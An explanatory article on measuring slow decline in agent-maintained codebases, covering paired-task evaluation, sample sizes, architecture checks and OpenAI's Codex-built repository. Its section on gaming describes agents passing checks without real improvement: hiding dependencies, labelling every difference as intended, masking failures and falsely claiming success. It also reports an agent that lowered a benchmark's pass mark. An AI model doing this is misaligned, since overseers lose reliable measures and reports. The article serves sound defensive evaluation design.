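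AI coding products often review their own pull requests (PRs). *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written PRs with an AI review. The same product had written and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product had reviewed 45,269 (some had both kinds of review). Of GitHub Copilot's PRs with an AI review, Copilot had reviewed 95.7% itself. Zhong and colleagues sampled 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written and reviewed the code.

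These figures show how often shared errors could matter, not how often they occur. One product can run several models, and two products can run the same one. Products also show no clear sign of leniency toward their own work. Three of the four reviewers that also write code left 58–65% more comments per PR on their own product's work. However, a small number of PRs accounted for most of the difference, and the PRs being compared may have differed.

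An AI judge from another developer might catch more, but it can't apply a project rule that isn't written down either. Adding the rule to the rubric should help, but only to a degree, since most violations remained even after Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant rules.

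## How could an evaluation detect slow decline in a large codebase?

A team could detect slow decline by having one agent attempt the same new tasks in two versions of the code, one that agents maintain and one that people maintain, and repeating the comparison every few months. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference in success rate takes more than 600 tasks, which few teams have. Teams with fewer tasks can still detect large losses. Any team can also check its code's structure automatically and track failures in production.

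Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples has grown to a million lines in 40 modules, such as invoicing, customers and reports. Its owners want to know whether an agent can look after this code for years. Their evaluation has six parts:

| Part | Detects | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from both versions | Lower success or more effort on real requests | Harm to changes nobody has asked for yet | Writing fair tests |
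| All earlier tests | Regressions in tested behaviour | Everything the tests leave out | Little, since the suite exists |
| Differential tests | Unintended changes in behaviour | Poor structure, and faults that both versions share | People's time to judge each difference |
| Fitness functions (automatic checks of architectural rules) | Dependencies that break a stated rule | Unstated rules and duplicated logic | Writing down the rules |
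| Random assignment of modules | Whether the agent's upkeep caused a difference | Effects that spread between modules | Less freedom to choose who does what |
| Production failures | Faults that reach users, including broken requirements that nobody recorded | Extra work that never causes a failure | Months of waiting |

### Two versions of the code

The most direct comparison is between the main version and a comparison branch, a separate copy of some modules in which developers make every change that the agent makes in the main version. Both copies have the same features, so each new task makes sense in both. But the company pays for this work twice, so it may only be able to afford a branch for four modules.

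The shop can pair the other 36 modules by size and activity, then toss a coin to decide which module in each pair goes to the agent and which to developers. The two modules receive different requests, so the shop compares how much each one's score has changed from its own starting point, as in the study of projects that adopted Cursor. If the agent's module declined more in 14 of the 18 pairs, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

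Developers tend to give agents the easier work, which weakens most studies of real repositories. Randomly assigning modules to agents or people solves this problem, but it can't isolate the modules completely. A shortcut in an agent's module may slow down the people who maintain a neighbouring one, which makes the two groups look more alike. The company also has to decide how much AI help its developers may use, or the two groups will gradually end up working the same way.

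The agent's instructions and any AI reviewers should stay the same throughout. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) measured how prompts affect eleven structural metrics and found that the size of the effect depends on the architecture being changed. An AI reviewer could also affect an architecture that no instruction had affected. The shop should include different kinds of modules, because a result for one kind may not hold for another.

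### A bank of real future tasks

The shop builds its tasks from requests that arrive after the agent has written the code:

1. On the first day of each quarter, the shop saves both versions of the code, together with the compilers and other tools needed to build them.
2. During the quarter, it records every request for a change. Afterwards it draws a random sample.
3. For each sampled request, a developer writes a short instruction and hidden tests.
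4. A second developer checks that every test follows from the instruction and that a correct solution can pass from either version.
5. A separate maintainer agent attempts each task from both saved versions.

The shop's agent can't have prepared for these requests. They are also a sample of the future work whose expected cost is F, because common kinds of request will appear in the bank more often than rare ones.

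The tests should check behaviour from outside the program. A test that calls an internal function by name will fail on any version without a function of that name, even if that version behaves correctly. For 108 of SWE-Maintain's 300 tasks, Pan and colleagues wrote the tests from the instruction alone, without consulting the developers' patch. The shop could do this for every task.

Two projects at Meta show how hard it is to automate this work. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a task bank from requests that Meta's developers had typed into a coding assistant. They started with tens of thousands of changes and ended up with 132 tasks. They searched only single-request conversations with one assistant, so a broader search would find more.

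Old code at Meta is hard to use in an evaluation because compilers and command-line tools can expire after 30 to 365 days, and the search services that agents rely on cover only the latest code. Jha and colleagues therefore took the current code and removed just the change that the agent had to make. This fails if later changes conflict with the removal, and such conflicts become more common as more changes are made. The method probably loses many tasks in tangled, frequently changed code, where decline would matter most. The shop avoids this loss by saving its tools and running each quarter's tasks promptly.

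Some requests also give away the answer. If a developer asks an agent to fix the failing checks on a numbered change, the agent can look up that number and find the finished solution. Jha and colleagues removed these requests.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) had no suitable tests for its tasks, so it used a language model to compare each patch with the change that developers had merged. Engineers checked 58 of the model's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the model had failed a patch for lacking details that were not in the task description. This method would be especially risky for comparing two versions of a codebase, because the merged change fits the version its author was working on.

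### Running and scoring the tasks

The maintainer agent attempts each task in a new session, with the same instruction and limits for both versions. The shop then records three results.

The first is whether the new task's tests pass, and the second is whether all earlier tests pass. The shop should separate earlier tests that already failed in the saved code from those the maintainer agent broke in the new attempt, because the existing failures come from earlier upkeep.

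The third is effort, measured in tokens, running time and the minutes a person spends getting the change ready to merge. Pan and colleagues compared effort only on tasks that agents solved from both starting points, because failed attempts stop at different times. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out tasks that one version made too hard to finish. The shop could also report the share of tasks solved within several budgets. For example, the maintainer agent might solve 50% of tasks from the developers' version and 40% from the agent's version within a million tokens, but 60% from both within five million. In that case, the agent's code is still workable but takes more tokens to change.

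Chance has a large effect on these results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. The shop should run some tasks twice from the same version to see how much noise to expect.

Evaluators should also check that the runs worked before interpreting the scores. In one trial by Shahidi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model identifier was invalid. The agent building the benchmark mistook the score for a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark.

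The shop repeats the evaluation each quarter because a loss may grow as changes accumulate. In SWE-Maintain, agents' solve rate was 4.0 points lower when they built on one earlier change of their own, and 7.2 points lower when they built on two. The third tasks differed from the second, which may account for some of the larger drop.

### How many paired tasks are enough?

The number of tasks depends on how often the two attempts disagree and on how large a difference the team wants to detect. *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, uses this formula, which Connor published in 1987:

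n = ((1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) ÷ g)²

In this formula, n is the number of paired tasks, d is the share of pairs with different outcomes, and g is the difference in success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of size g.

Suppose 20% of pairs disagree and the shop wants to detect a 5-point loss. Then d = 0.20 and g = 0.05:

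n = ((1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.444) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 626

In a typical result, about 78 tasks would pass only from the developers' version, 47 would pass only from the agent's, and the other 501 would have the same result from both. The assumed 20% disagreement rate is realistic, since 20.6% of pairs in SWE-Maintain disagreed when success also required passing all earlier tests. Using 20.6% raises the number of tasks needed from 626 to 645.

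Smaller differences take far more tasks:

| Difference to detect | Paired tasks needed if 20% of pairs disagree |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,923 |
| 5 points | 626 |
| 10 points | 155 |
| 15 points | 68 |

A comparison of two models at Meta fits these figures. Shahidi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's pass rate was 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but they needed 552 tasks from five groups of teams to establish this. In the smallest group, with 42 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 points lower, so someone who looked only at that group might have chosen the weaker model.

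The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same module often succeed or fail together. If each module supplies m tasks and ρ is the correlation between their results, the team needs more:

n for clustered tasks = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 10 tasks per module and a correlation of 0.05, the number of tasks needed rises from 626 to 908. Judging by its published margins of error, clustering had a smaller effect in SWE-Maintain and would raise the number only to about 770. But Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the margin of error on one reading test was three times as wide after allowing for related questions, which would require nine times as many tasks. Spreading tasks over more modules helps. If the shop's comparison branch covers only four modules, even a precise result for those four reveals little about the other 36.

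Running each task several times reduces the noise too. In Shahidi and colleagues' other benchmarks, up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, so chance could account for most of a 20% disagreement rate. If chance accounts for three quarters of that rate, a formula by Miller, which differs slightly from Connor's, gives about 275 tasks with four runs from each version, instead of 628 with one. This takes more computing time, because the number of agent runs rises from about 1,250 to 2,200.

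Repeated runs can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of its 500 tasks, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs would measure the difference on these 500 tasks precisely, but the model could still do worse on others.

### A team with 60 tasks

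Suppose the modules in the comparison branch receive 60 suitable requests a quarter. The team would then have only about a 14% chance of detecting a 5-point loss, and the loss would have to be about 16 points for an 80% chance. Even if both versions scored the same, the 95% confidence interval would run from an 11-point loss to an 11-point gain, so finding "no significant decline" would not show that the codebase had held steady.

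After a year, the shop has 240 tasks and can reliably detect a loss of about 8 points. It would need more than two and a half years to collect 626 tasks. If the code is getting steadily worse, a yearly average also understates the latest loss, so the shop should plot each quarter's result with its margin of error.

Small teams can detect more real differences with the same tasks by choosing a suitable statistical test. The usual test for paired results is McNemar's, which has several versions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version detects real differences considerably less often than the "mid-p" version, so the mid-p version is better when tasks are scarce. Teams can also pool their results with those of other teams in the same company.

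Writing the tests takes longer than running the agents. A round of about 480 agent runs can finish within a few hours, according to Shahidi and colleagues, so 1,252 runs are manageable. But at three hours per task, writing tests for 626 tasks takes 1,878 hours, or roughly a developer's working year. A team could instead keep only merged changes that already have good tests, but Jimenez and colleagues kept just 2.5% of the pull requests they collected for SWE-bench. At that rate, a team would need about 25,000 pull requests to get 626 tasks, more than most teams have.

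### Checks between the quarterly runs

The remaining parts don't need hundreds of tasks and can reveal problems sooner. Differential testing suits the shop because the shop already has realistic inputs. Every night, the shop can replay 100,000 recorded orders on the latest code and the previous day's. If 40 orders produce different invoices, a developer checks whether anyone meant to change them. This could reveal that the agent had removed the untested rounding rule that one customer depends on.

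A fitness function can be a short test, like those that teams write with ArchUnit for Java. This one lists what each module may use:

```python
ALLOWED = {
    "invoicing": {"customers.api", "tax.api"},
    "reports": {"invoicing.api", "billing.rounding"},
}

def test_module_boundaries():
    for module, allowed in ALLOWED.items():
        assert imports_of(module) <= allowed
```

The helper `imports_of` collects everything a module imports, and `<=` checks that all of it is on the list. The test would fail if invoicing imported `customers.storage`, as it did in the earlier address example. It wouldn't detect the duplicate rounding function `to_cents`, because that function breaks no import rule.

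Researchers studying open-source projects usually can't measure this kind of erosion because they don't know what the designers intended. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* therefore counted general warning signs, such as dependency cycles and oversized packages. The shop can write down its own intended architecture and count how often changes depart from it. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents' code by comparing the code's dependencies with declared constraints.

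To use production failures as evidence, the shop traces each one to the change and module that caused it and follows every change for at least a year. It should record the number of failures and how long each repair took. Because the shop randomly assigned each module to the agent or the developers, a higher failure rate in the agent's modules would be evidence that the agent maintains code less well than the developers do. But failures are rare, so a large difference can arise by chance. If the developers' modules had 40 failures in a year and the agent's had 60, or 50% more, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. One bad release can also cause several failures, which weakens the evidence further.

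### How the scores could be gamed

An agent, or a manager with a target to meet, can improve most of these scores without making the code easier to change. If the people who configure the agent can read the task bank, they can tune it to those tasks. The organization should keep the bank outside the repository and replace the tasks every quarter. It should also run the earlier tests from saved copies, so that nobody can pass them by loosening an assertion.

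The agent being evaluated could leave notes in the code that help the maintainer agent. This is only a problem if the notes are useless to everyone else. Good documentation makes later changes easier, so the evaluation should reward it.

Fitness functions lose much of their value as a measure once the agent has to pass them. Every merged change then follows the rules, but the agent may have put a forbidden dependency somewhere the check doesn't cover, such as a database query that reads another module's table. The shop can make most rules compulsory and keep a few for measurement only. An agent can easily pass differential tests by labelling every difference as intended, so someone other than the change's author should decide which ones are.

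Random assignment fails if developers quietly take over the agent's hardest requests, so the shop should count each request under the module's original assignment, whoever does the work. Code can also lower the count of production failures by hiding them, as the patch that caught every `OSError` would. Customer complaints and corrections to stored data may reveal these hidden failures.

Evaluators should never score an agent on its own account of its work. Shahidi and colleagues tested a grader that read only the agents' reports, not the code. It passed 90–96% of attempts, while the real grader passed 64–73% of the same work. They also told an agent to edit nothing and claim success, and a grader that checked the code failed every one of those attempts.

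### A million lines written by Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a product that has many of these checks but not the comparison. It reports that a team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and let Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the repository had about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. The team grew from three engineers to seven. OpenAI sells Codex, so this isn't an independent account.

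The team gave the code a strict structure from the start. It divided each business area into six layers (types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI), and code could depend on other layers in only one direction. Code could use shared services, such as logins, only through a single interface. Codex wrote the tools that enforced these rules, and others that limited file size and checked names. The tools' error messages included instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Lopopolo says that teams usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that coding agents need it early.

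These rules didn't prevent the code from getting worse. Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers spent every Friday, 20% of their working week, cleaning up, but they couldn't keep pace with the agent's output. They then wrote "golden principles", such as using shared code instead of writing new helper functions. Codex now regularly searches the repository for violations, updates a quality grade for each area and opens small pull requests to fix what it finds. People can review most of these in under a minute.

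The engineers aren't required to review pull requests, and agents do most of the reviewing. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request. At the reported rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have to read more than 2,300 new lines a day to keep up.

The account is good evidence that agents can build a working product of this size, and that this team considered regular clean-up necessary. It doesn't show that the clean-up works. Lopopolo gives no defect rate, no figures for how long similar changes took in the first month and the fifth, and no comparison with code that lacked the rules or the clean-up. He estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but doesn't explain how he made the estimate.

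He does report that output per engineer rose as the team grew, which counts against a rapid decline. But the rise could partly reflect smaller pull requests, or the improvements made to the agent and its tools during the same months. He also says that the team doesn't yet know how the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, says that rules and checks can make some of developers' experience explicit but "can only go so far".

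OpenAI could test its recurring clean-up quite easily, because every business area has the same layers. It could switch off the clean-up in a randomly chosen half of the areas for three months, then have one agent attempt similar new tasks in both halves. If 2.5% of its 1,500 pull requests yielded usable tasks, as in SWE-bench, it would have only about 38 ready-made tasks and would need to write more.

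### Which maintainer should attempt the tasks?

How much work a change takes depends on who makes it, so the evaluation measures decline only for the maintainer it uses. That maintainer should stay the same from quarter to quarter, because switching to a better model could hide a decline in the code. Companies withdraw their hosted models over time, so the team should choose an open-weight model, whose files it can keep. When the team switches models, it should run the old and new ones side by side for one quarter.

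The maintainer agent should also run a different model from the one that wrote the code, because an agent may find its own habits easier to follow than other agents do. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, because in their experiment each system continued its own work.

Some people would object to evaluating with today's models, because the next ones may repair today's technical debt cheaply. Some evidence supports this. In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. Agents also ported Bun to Rust in 11 days, a job that would once have seemed too expensive to attempt.

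Neither SWE-CI nor the Bun port shows that a new model can repair an old model's code with little effort. In SWE-CI, each model started from code that people had written and then built on its own changes. The Bun port kept the old design and depended on an excellent test suite. A stronger model also can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as why the shop rounds one customer's prices down.

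Waiting to restructure code also slows the work done in the meantime. Suppose restructuring the invoicing module would take 200 hours now, but next year's agent could do it with 20 hours of human supervision. Waiting would save 180 hours. But if the shop makes 300 changes to the module before then, and each takes a person 40 minutes longer than it would after restructuring, the shop loses 200 hours. With only 100 changes it would lose about 67 hours, and waiting would be the better choice. The shop can roughly estimate the extra time per change from the quarterly results instead of guessing.

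The opposite objection is that the evaluation should use people. The shop will still need developers who understand the code if the agent fails during an outage or its provider raises prices. Developers who neither write nor read the code may lose that understanding even if the code stays well organised, and an agent's success rate would not measure that loss.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Code review spreads knowledge within a team, and at the company that set out to double its output with AI, people reviewed a shrinking share of pull requests. Lopopolo writes that his team organises its repository mainly for Codex to understand, and that the code doesn't always match people's preferences. As evidence against the argument, *Echoes of AI* found no clear slowdown when developers extended AI-assisted code, though the program was small and the AI tools were older.

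The shop could measure both effects by timing people on a small sample of tasks once a year. Timing developers new to the company would show whether the agent's code is harder to learn than human-written code. Timing developers who used to work on the agent's modules would show how much they have forgotten, if the shop had also timed them on similar tasks before the agent took over. These trials would detect only large differences, since even *Echoes of AI*, with far more developers, could easily have missed a medium-sized one.
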